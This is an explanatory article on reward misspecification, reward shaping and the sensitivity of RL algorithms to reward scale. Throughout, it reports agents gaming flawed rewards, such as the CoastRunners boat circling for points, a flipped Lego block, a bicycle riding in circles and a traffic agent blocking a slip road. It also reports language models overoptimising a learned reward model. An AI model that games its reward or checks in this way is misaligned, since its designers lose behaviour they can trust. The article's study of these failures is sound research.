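# Reward misspecification and the overfitting of engineered rewards to particular reinforcement learning algorithms

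## Rewards, task metrics and learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one, without being told which action was right. Its learning algorithm changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward, so a person who wants a job done has to express it as a reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most researchers never have to write one, because the standard benchmarks include it. Engineers working on a new application do, and Roy counts writing a reward function among the hardest parts of using reinforcement learning.

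A reward function can go wrong in two ways. In reward misspecification, the rewards don't match what the designer wants, so the agent can get a high reward by doing the wrong thing. In reward overfitting, the function works well with the algorithm and settings on which the designer tuned it but badly with others, much as an overfitted statistical model fits the data used to build it and little else. Distinguishing the two problems requires some formal terms.

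### States, policies and returns

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six items: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a distribution D₀ of starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

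A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may choose at random with fixed probabilities. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of the discount factor:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to the last step.

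Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 immediately, which ends the episode, or walk for two steps with no reward and collect 10 on the third. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so walking is better. With the same rewards but γ = 0.5, walking has a return of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so taking the 3 is better.

An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The discount factor is formally part of the problem, but engineers in practice pick a value that lets their algorithm learn. Booth and colleagues therefore treat it as another hyperparameter, a setting that a person fixes before training starts.

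### The designer's measure and the agent's reward

The designer also needs a way to judge the finished behaviour, such as whether the robot reached the goal or how many games the program won. This task metric need not be the reward function. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, complain that research typically helps an agent reach its goals "however they came to be defined" and ignores how those goals relate to the designer's. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, make the same distinction using an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but an animal learns from rewards inside its own nervous system, which can come from activities, such as play, that are only distantly connected with producing offspring. Their framework therefore uses a fitness function to score an agent's whole lifetime and a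 separate reward function from which the agent learns during that lifetime.

The obvious way to avoid the problems of engineered rewards is to use the task metric as the reward function. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend something close to this in the standard reinforcement learning textbook, where they say the reward should specify what the agent should achieve but not how. Booth and colleagues quote this advice and add in a footnote that Sutton and Barto depart from it when they add an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.

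The difficulty with using task metrics as rewards is that they are often sparse. An agent receives a sparse reward only on rare events such as success, and a dense reward at most steps. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparsity precisely by treating an MDP as a graph whose edges are the possible transitions. Reward density is the fraction of edges whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is the reward (usually zero) on most edges. A reward is sparse when this fraction is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no cut-off, so it can only be used to compare how sparse the rewards of different problems are.

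When the reward depends only on success, an agent that has not yet succeeded gets the same reward whatever it does, so its algorithm cannot tell better actions from worse ones. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the typical case, a reward of 0 when the system is within some tolerance of its target and −1 otherwise. Early in training, the agent hardly ever hits the target. The common remedy is to base the reward on distance from the target, so that it increases as the agent gets closer.

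Sparse rewards hinder learning much more on some tasks than on others. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. A thousand training steps raised its success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%, but on FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate only went from 2.4% to 2.5%. Sparse rewards can also slow learning without changing the final result. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal towards a target orientation. With a sparse reward of −1 for every step and 100 on arrival, the agent learned more slowly over five training runs than with a dense reward, but ended up equally good.

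A third experiment kept the task fixed and changed the model being trained. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), language models were trained to restore a document to its original order, and the sparse reward was given only for a perfect ordering. On a test of long-text ability, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well after training with the sparse reward as after training with partial credit, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse with the sparse reward. The researchers hypothesize that unstable training was the cause. These results fit the argument of *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

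Even so, practitioners often use denser rewards. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function within the past year, and 15 had shaped it, meaning they had added rewards to guide learning rather than to define the task. Thirteen had changed the reward function because the agent had got stuck at an unsatisfactory level of performance. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses separate symbols for the original reward, which specifies the task, and the designed reward, which a teacher supplies to speed up learning, and it measures performance by the original. This is good practice because the added rewards also count towards the return and, according to the process systems survey, can pull the agent towards a worse policy.

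### From rewards to a policy

The same rewards can pass through quite different machinery on the way to a policy. Five algorithms matter most here.

**Q-learning** keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action: an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

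Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. If α = 0.05 and every entry in the table starts at zero, a first reward of 1 raises one entry to 0.05. The entry for the step before it rises only on a later visit, so a distant reward affects the entries for earlier steps slowly. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

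**DDQN** (double deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states the agent has never visited. It uses one copy of the network to select the best next action and another to estimate that action's value, because using a single copy for both tends to produce overestimates.

**A2C**, advantage actor-critic, trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that predicts the return from each state. The algorithm makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic predicted and less probable when it turns out worse.

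**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) also raises or lowers the probability of each action according to how its result compares with a critic's prediction. It removes the incentive to change those probabilities by a large amount in any one update, which limits how much a single batch of lucky or unlucky experience can alter the policy.

**SAC** (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for random choices to the agent's reward. A temperature setting determines how much this randomness is worth relative to the original reward.

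Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and the environment a learning context. A reward function and a learning context are together enough to train a policy, but neither is enough alone.

### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Singh, Lewis and Barto invented a small test world that makes all these parts easy to see at once, and Booth and colleagues adapted it for their experiments on reward design. The world is a square grid, 6 × 6 in the original and either 6 × 6 or 4 × 4 in the adaptation, with walls that block some moves. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary between training runs but not within a run. In the adaptation, an episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square in one of four directions, eats, or drinks.

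The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, but thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step, so the agent cannot stay at the food and eat indefinitely. The state consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty.

The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not itself count toward the metric, but an optimal agent still moves back and forth between the two corners, eating until it becomes thirsty and then returning to drink.

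The farther food is from water, the less likely an agent that has just drunk is to reach food before getting thirsty again. On the 4 × 4 grid, the walls put food and water 3 steps apart in the easiest of the twelve layouts and 9 apart in the hardest. The agent's chance of reaching food without getting thirsty is 0.9³, or about 73%, over 3 steps and about 39% over 9. Over the 16 steps of the hardest 6 × 6 layout, it is below 19%.

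Reward functions in this world depend only on hunger and thirst, not position, so four numbers describe one completely, in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. The task metric, used directly as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. It is sparse because the agent is free of hunger only just after a meal, on the food square. Under the rules above, only 2 of the 34 situations that can arise on a 4 × 4 grid give any reward. The learning algorithms that Booth and colleagues offered their participants could still all learn from it. A dense alternative is [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which was the best of 3,240 candidates that Singh and colleagues searched in the original version, where the agent lives one long life without episodes. This reward penalizes hunger by 0.01, or by 0.05 if the agent is also thirsty, so drinking reduces the penalty even before the first meal.

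### Optimal policies and learned policies

One can ask which policy is optimal under a reward function like this, and which policy a given algorithm actually learns from it.

The rules of Hungry Thirsty are fully known, so a computer can closely approximate an optimal policy without trial and error. Booth and colleagues did this with value iteration, which starts from rough values for every state and recomputes them from the transition rules until they stop changing. They then compared the resulting policy with the one that is optimal under [0, 0, 1, 1], scoring both by the task metric. The reward function is valid for that layout of food and water if the scores match, and invalid if the resulting policy scores lower. Validity can depend on the layout and the discount factor, but not on the learning algorithm.

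The reward function [0, 1, 0, 1] gives the agent a reward of 1 on every step when it is not thirsty. The policy with the highest return is to walk to the water and drink on every remaining step. An algorithm that learns this policy has maximized the return, but the agent never eats, so it scores zero on the task metric.

FlowFree shows the opposite failure. The reward of 1 for a correct solution matched what the designers wanted, since a policy that maximised it would solve every puzzle, but the model made no progress in a thousand training steps. A reward can also fail in this way with one algorithm but not another. Booth and colleagues found a Hungry Thirsty reward, valid at least when food and water are in adjacent corners, from which DDQN learned to keep the agent fed and A2C learned almost nothing. Value iteration would not have revealed this, because its result is the same whichever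 learning algorithm the designer later uses.

An invalid reward can also produce good behaviour for a while. If the agent explores little or training stops early, it may learn the intended behaviour before it finds the unintended behaviour that gets a higher reward. The designer then sees a high score on the task metric and has no reason to suspect the reward. A stronger algorithm or a longer run may improve results when a reward is valid but hard to learn from, but when the reward is invalid, it makes the agent more likely to find the bad policy.

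## How a written reward comes to favour the wrong behaviour

If a learning algorithm always found the policy with the highest expected return and the behaviour were still bad, the fault would lie in the reward function. The designer could look for it on paper by calculating the returns of good and bad trajectories. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend such a check in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The designer picks two trajectories that everybody would rank the same way and checks whether the better one has the higher return. If it doesn't, the reward is misspecified, and it is also invalid if the error affects the top of the ranking.

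### Omissions and proxies

Whatever a reward function leaves out makes no difference to the return, so an optimal agent will give up any amount of it for a small gain in something the reward counts. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores how the passengers feel. Hard acceleration and braking then carry no penalty, so the agent will use them whenever they save time. The designer has to think of everything that matters in advance, which for driving includes journey time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car, according to Knox and colleagues.

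Designers can easily leave a necessary condition out of a reward, even for a small task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent wasn't touching the block. Turning the block upside down also raises that face and is easier than picking the block up and placing it accurately, so the agent flipped it. To rule this out, the designers would have had to add that the top face must be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss before seeing the flipped block.

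A designer can also have the right goal but be wrong about the environment. In another case, a bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was meant to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Its designer had presumably assumed that moving forward would require walking.

Often the designer knows what the goal is but can't easily measure it, and so rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and they included the game in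 an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, nobody could score as much by completing the course in the normal way. Finishing limits how many targets a boat can hit, whereas a boat in the lagoon can keep collecting points as long as the game continues.

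The score was a sound measure of how people play. People want to finish the race, so a person with a high score has usually raced well. This correlation between scoring high and racing well held for the behaviour the researchers had in mind, but not for behaviour nobody had tried. Knox and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

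A correctly written reward can still sacrifice one aim to another. Knox and colleagues consider a designer who cares about both fuel and collisions. A penalty for using fuel discourages acceleration, including acceleration that would avoid a crash. But if the designer has set the weights correctly, the penalty for crashing is so much larger that the fuel penalty hardly affects how often the car crashes. When every term measures something the designer wants, optimisation may lower one term but raises the total. If one of the terms is a proxy, optimisation can leave the designer worse off overall. Knox and colleagues also dislike the usual name for this result, "reward hacking", because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a bad function.

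### Weights, and how many crashes a driving reward allows

Most rewards with several aims are weighted sums, and the weights are hard to choose because the aims are measured in different units. Breaking traffic law, for instance, can lead to fines, lost time and in some cases imprisonment, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Terms can also overlap: if one penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice.

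A single reward term can also be wrong, even when it looks natural. Suppose a driving reward measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather commute in the second.

To find out how well researchers had chosen their weights, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These included every paper they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from specialist venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, episode endings and time steps, so they asked the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten tasks,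 which left nine reward functions to test for how they treat crashes.

They first compared two trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car to a certain collision, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

The reward that came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, can score a crash higher than staying parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. On a 1 km route, a car that accelerates to 60 km/h and crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for ending up outside its lane and, as Knox and colleagues describe the formula, 0.00002 for being completely destroyed. The total is about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

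The other two reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked. To see how much risk they allowed, Knox and colleagues added a third trajectory, a successful drive, and asked how often the car would have to succeed before driving was worth as much as not driving. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which the expected returns are equal:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

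One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It charges 0.01 points for each step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so its return is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway has a return of −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A parked car runs into the time limit of 20 seconds after 100 steps and has a return of −1. Solving for p gives

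p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

At that probability, a car completes about five crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash itself happens after half of one, so the distance driven per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × 0.02 km ≈ 0.11 km.

Any car that can drive further than 110 metres between crashes therefore has a higher expected return than one that stays parked.

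The most cautious of the nine was the reward for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It gave driving and parking equal value at about 1 km per crash. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, but their result follows from about −2,342, the value their stated formula gives, so the printed figure looks like an error.) For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American 16- and 17-year-olds drive between police-reported collisions when legally drunk, using the crash rate for that age group and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. The LeTS-Drive reward would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers.

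These figures depend on rough guesses about speeds and route lengths, but better guesses would hardly close a gap of 2,000. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would make a distant crash matter even less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty 30 seconds ahead keeps about 5% of its weight.

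A practical argument for small crash penalties is that an agent that has barely learned to steer will crash constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that the right weight for a collision is part of the task and shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. A designer could start training from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

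Software can undo even a well-chosen weight. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about clipping, which cuts off every reward at a fixed maximum and minimum. If a collision has a penalty of 1,000,000 and arriving has a reward of 1, clipping both to the range from −1 to 1 makes the penalty only as large as the reward.

### Forgetting that rewards add up

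A penalty that looks large beside the reward for one step can be small beside the reward for a whole episode. One of the nine driving rewards, written for motorways, subtracted 10 points for a collision and gave 1 point for each time step at top speed. Ten steps at top speed were therefore enough to offset a collision. Knox and colleagues didn't know how long a step was in that simulator, but if it ran at 30 steps a second, as they assumed, ten steps would take a third of a second.

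The same mistake appears in much simpler problems, such as the grid in Knox's slides, where the agent has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step until the goal works because the return is then the negative of the time taken. To encourage progress, a designer might instead give a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Without discounting, the return is then the number of steps towards the goal, which the agent can increase indefinitely by repeatedly stepping away and back, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

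Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Just over half submitted one that was invalid in at least one layout of food and water. Booth and colleagues found that the main cause was setting the numbers by judging how good or bad each situation was. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% of them used this approach. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would be in each situation. Earlier work had found the same habit in non-experts who trained an agent by giving it feedback.

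One participant gave the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, a reward of 1.0 and the worst, being both, −1.0. The participant considered thirst worse than hunger, so being only hungry earned 0.3 and being only thirsty earned −0.35. This is quite reasonable as a ranking of states, but Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

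A rough calculation shows why. Take the hardest 4 × 4 layout, in which food and water are nine steps apart, and an agent that has just drunk. If it stays where it is and keeps drinking, it will always be hungry and will occasionally be thirsty. Assume that thirst returns with probability 0.1 after any step on which the agent wasn't thirsty, even if it was drinking, and that the next drink ends it. The agent is then thirsty on one step in eleven, and its average reward per step is

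(10/11) × 0.3 − (1/11) × 1.0 ≈ 0.18.

Now suppose that it goes for food and is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way. It earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there. At the food it can eat until thirst returns, and on average this gives it nine steps of being neither hungry nor thirsty, at 1.0 each. It then has to walk nine steps back to the water while both hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 each:

9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 2.7.

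The agent loses as much reward walking home as it earned from the whole meal. The trip takes 27 steps, so it earns an average of 0.1 per step, a little over half of what the agent gets by staying put.

This calculation leaves out the final drink, the end of the episode, and the single step on which the agent has just eaten but is already thirsty, which takes 0.35 off the total. It also leaves out discounting, which slightly favours the trip because the heavily penalised walk comes last. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lucky trip is worth about 3.3 and spending the same 27 steps at the water is worth about 4.3, so staying there is still better.

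The most important omission is that the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty. If it gets thirsty after k steps and turns back, it earns about 0.3k on the way out and loses k on the way home. Including these failed trips, an agent that keeps setting out for food averages about −0.05 per step.

When food and water are three steps apart, however, the same calculation gives about 0.39 per step for an agent that keeps fetching food, twice what it gets at the water. By this estimate, the reward favours the right behaviour in the easiest layout but the wrong behaviour in the hardest. Booth and colleagues confirmed this pattern for another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but invalid with them in opposite corners. They take such cases as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written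 reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

The participant who wrote that second reward remarked during the session that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of searching for food. Yet the submitted reward gives the agent 0.5 in that situation.

The remark isn't quite right either, because the number's sign doesn't matter. Every episode of Hungry Thirsty lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers lowers every policy's undiscounted total by the same 60 points. The first participant's reward would become [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7]. The agent would then get zero reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and in the hardest layout it should still stay at the water. Whether it should stay depends on whether the gain from eating outweighs the reward lost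 on the walk back.

When the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts, adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy. If the designer adds 2 to the grid reward of −1 per step, every step before the goal earns 1, and the optimal policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

### Shaping

Formally, reward shaping gives the agent the sum of a true reward r and a shaping reward F. If F is large and the agent can collect it repeatedly, the optimal policy may be to collect F without pursuing r.

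In a famous example from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Reward shaping* (2021), a set of notes on the subject, the agent got a reward whenever it made progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

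Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe from this. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. They proved that the optimal policy remains optimal if the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

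[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), and the third takes it away again. This continues to the end of the episode and leaves only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, the first of these terms is zero. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

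For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent starts 100 metres away, rides 10 metres closer and then rides back. The original kind of reward would give it something for riding closer and nothing for riding back, so it would gain from every loop. The potential-based reward gives it 10 points for riding closer and takes them away when it rides back. An agent that reaches the goal collects 100 points in total whatever route it takes, so it can't gain from a detour.

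A designer could treat thirst in the same way by adding a potential-based term to the sparse Hungry Thirsty reward [0, 0, 1, 1], with a potential of 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. Without discounting, this term adds 1 point when the agent ends its thirst and subtracts 1 when thirst returns, so the agent learns that drinking is useful but gains no lasting reward from standing at the water. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study couldn't have written this reward because they could only assign numbers to single situations, and a potential-based reward depends on two successive states.

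Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from harmless operations such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other kind of added reward changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. A different shaping reward may still be safe in a particular task, but someone has to show that it is. The theorem's own conditions also need checking, and Knox warns in his slides that people often overlook them. In the driving case, suppose that the potential is minus the distance to the destination and that a crash ends the episode. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero after a crash, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the total reward, and its value depends on where the car crashed.

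The theorem concerns only which policies are optimal, but designers add shaping to speed up learning. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, found a theoretical reason why shaping can do this. He measured an environment's difficulty by its maximum expected hitting cost, roughly the reward an agent has to forgo to get from one state to another in the worst case. Potential-based shaping can change this quantity, but by at most a factor of two.

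The papers in the driving review made little use of the theorem. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers included shaping, which encouraged behaviour ranging from staying in the middle of the lane to overtaking. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. Only two of these eight acknowledged using shaping, and none separated the shaping reward from the true one or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

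These hints can lead to worse driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a driver from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the researchers reported that their agent didn't take the best line round the track, partly because it "will always try to remain in the track center", as they had rewarded it for doing. Knox and colleagues saw no failures as spectacular as the bicycle's in these papers. They suspect that the designers had adjusted their rewards by trial and error and would have noticed any agent that drove in circles. Subtler flaws, such as a poor racing line, are easier to miss.

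Krakovna and colleagues regard CoastRunners as another case of shaping, in which the targets were hints along the way that weren't potential-based. OpenAI presents the score as a proxy for winning. Both descriptions fit, but the difference affects how to repair the reward. Making the targets potential-based would remove the gain from circling, but it wouldn't give the agent any reason to finish the race, because the game never rewarded finishing. The designer would first have to add a true reward for finishing, which the shaping could then supplement.

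### Rewards that only partly agree

Potential-based shaping protects the best policy. From a proxy, a designer might want a broader guarantee, that an agent which improves by the proxy never gets worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. They call the two functions hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

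J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement by one reward and a loss by the other.

Their main result concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which includes every policy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. On this set, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless for training.

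Expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that can randomise its actions can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits. Each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If these directions differ at all between two reward functions, some small change in behaviour raises one return while lowering the other.

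Even a good reward function can be hackable in this sense. Singh, Lewis and Barto found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] was the best reward for their version of Hungry Thirsty. Suppose the agent starts at the water, three steps from the food, having just drunk. If it goes to the food, eats until thirsty and never drinks again, it is free of hunger on an average of about 7 steps out of 200. Its return is about −5.5, because it is thirsty for nearly the whole episode. If it stays at the water and drinks, it never eats and so scores zero on the task metric, but its return is about −2.7. The reward therefore ranks the worse policy higher. This does no harm to a perfect optimiser, since an agent that fetches both food and water has a much higher return than under either policy.

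The result of Skalse and colleagues rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict much about any particular reward. Their definition counts a disagreement of any size over any two policies, including policies that no learning algorithm would settle on. They also showed that if the agent can choose only among finitely many policies, there are always pairs of reward functions that differ in a meaningful way and still aren't hackable. In practice a designer has to worry about the policies the agent is likely to reach, which depend partly on how well it optimises.

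### Better optimisers

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a slightly misspecified reward may be harmless with a weak algorithm but harmful with a strong one, though they did not test this.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments (a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a blood glucose model and an Atari game) and trained agents of differing ability on them. They varied ability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, and how precisely the agent could act or observe. They knew the true reward in each case, so they could compare it with the faulty one. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

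In one example, neural networks controlled some of the cars in traffic joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the networks were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to help traffic merge, while larger ones learned to stop a car on the slip road and block the vehicles behind it. This raised the average speed because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, even though the blocked cars waited indefinitely. The behaviour changed abruptly as networks got larger, so a designer who had tested only the smaller ones would have had little warning.

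Larger agents don't always seem to exploit a flawed reward more. Later in 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, studied language models trained on a reward predicted by another model. As training continued, the predicted reward kept rising while the reward the researchers treated as true eventually fell. Larger language models started from a better level and gained less from training, but the gap between the predicted and true rewards grew to about the same size as for smaller ones. The gap did shrink when the model predicting the reward was larger or had learned from more data. The "true" reward also came from a model, so this isn't direct evidence about what people want. It does suggest that the danger from extra capability depends on the flaw. In the traffic simulator, larger networks could find a high-reward policy that smaller ones had missed,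 but where agents of every size can already exploit a flaw, making them larger need not make things worse.

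## Why algorithms learn differently from equivalent rewards

A perfect optimiser would learn equally good behaviour from any two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order. Practical algorithms can learn different behaviour from two such functions because they use the individual rewards, not the ranking. These rewards affect how far each update moves the policy, the size of the values a critic has to predict, and which action the agent tries next.

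### Scale

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero also takes the same actions. At every stage of training, each entry is c times as large as it would have been without the scaling, so the highest entry in each state is still the highest.

A2C isn't immune. In its simplest form, the actor's parameters θ change after each step by

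Δθ = α (G − v(s)) ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is the learning rate, G the return the agent obtained, v(s) the critic's prediction of it, and the last factor the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. If the rewards and predictions are ten times as large, so is the change. This makes it hard to use one learning rate on several tasks, as Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out.

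Hessel and colleagues tested how the scale of rewards affects learning on a chain of nine states. The agent starts in the middle. Moving left gives a reward of −1, moving right gives 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end, and reaching the right end gives an additional 9. They trained A2C for 5,000 steps with all rewards multiplied by a constant, and performance fell quickly when the constant was much smaller or larger than 1. Retuning the learning rate for each constant would have solved this in such a small problem, but they say it isn't enough in larger ones.

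Neural networks add another difficulty, because the critic has to output numbers of the right size. SAC's critics, for example, learn by reducing the squared difference between their predictions and their targets (*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, 2026). Errors ten times as large make this loss a hundred times as large, which changes its influence relative to any other terms in the training objective. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018) gives an example from DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. Some versions penalise large network weights, and this penalty can be negligible or can outweigh the critic's prediction error, depending on the size of the rewards.

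DQN, the predecessor of DDQN, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work on many Atari games with different reward scales. As with the clipped crash penalty in Knox's slides, this can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Hessel and colleagues note that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much. Ten targets worth 10 points each then count ten times as much as one target worth 500.

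Several research groups had been multiplying rewards by a constant, often 0.1, to get better results from DDPG. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested a range of constants on tasks including HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah with constants below 0.01. The effect of rescaling varied with the environment and the constant, and it changed when they added layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network. They took this as a sign that the sensitivity comes from deep networks and gradient-based training.

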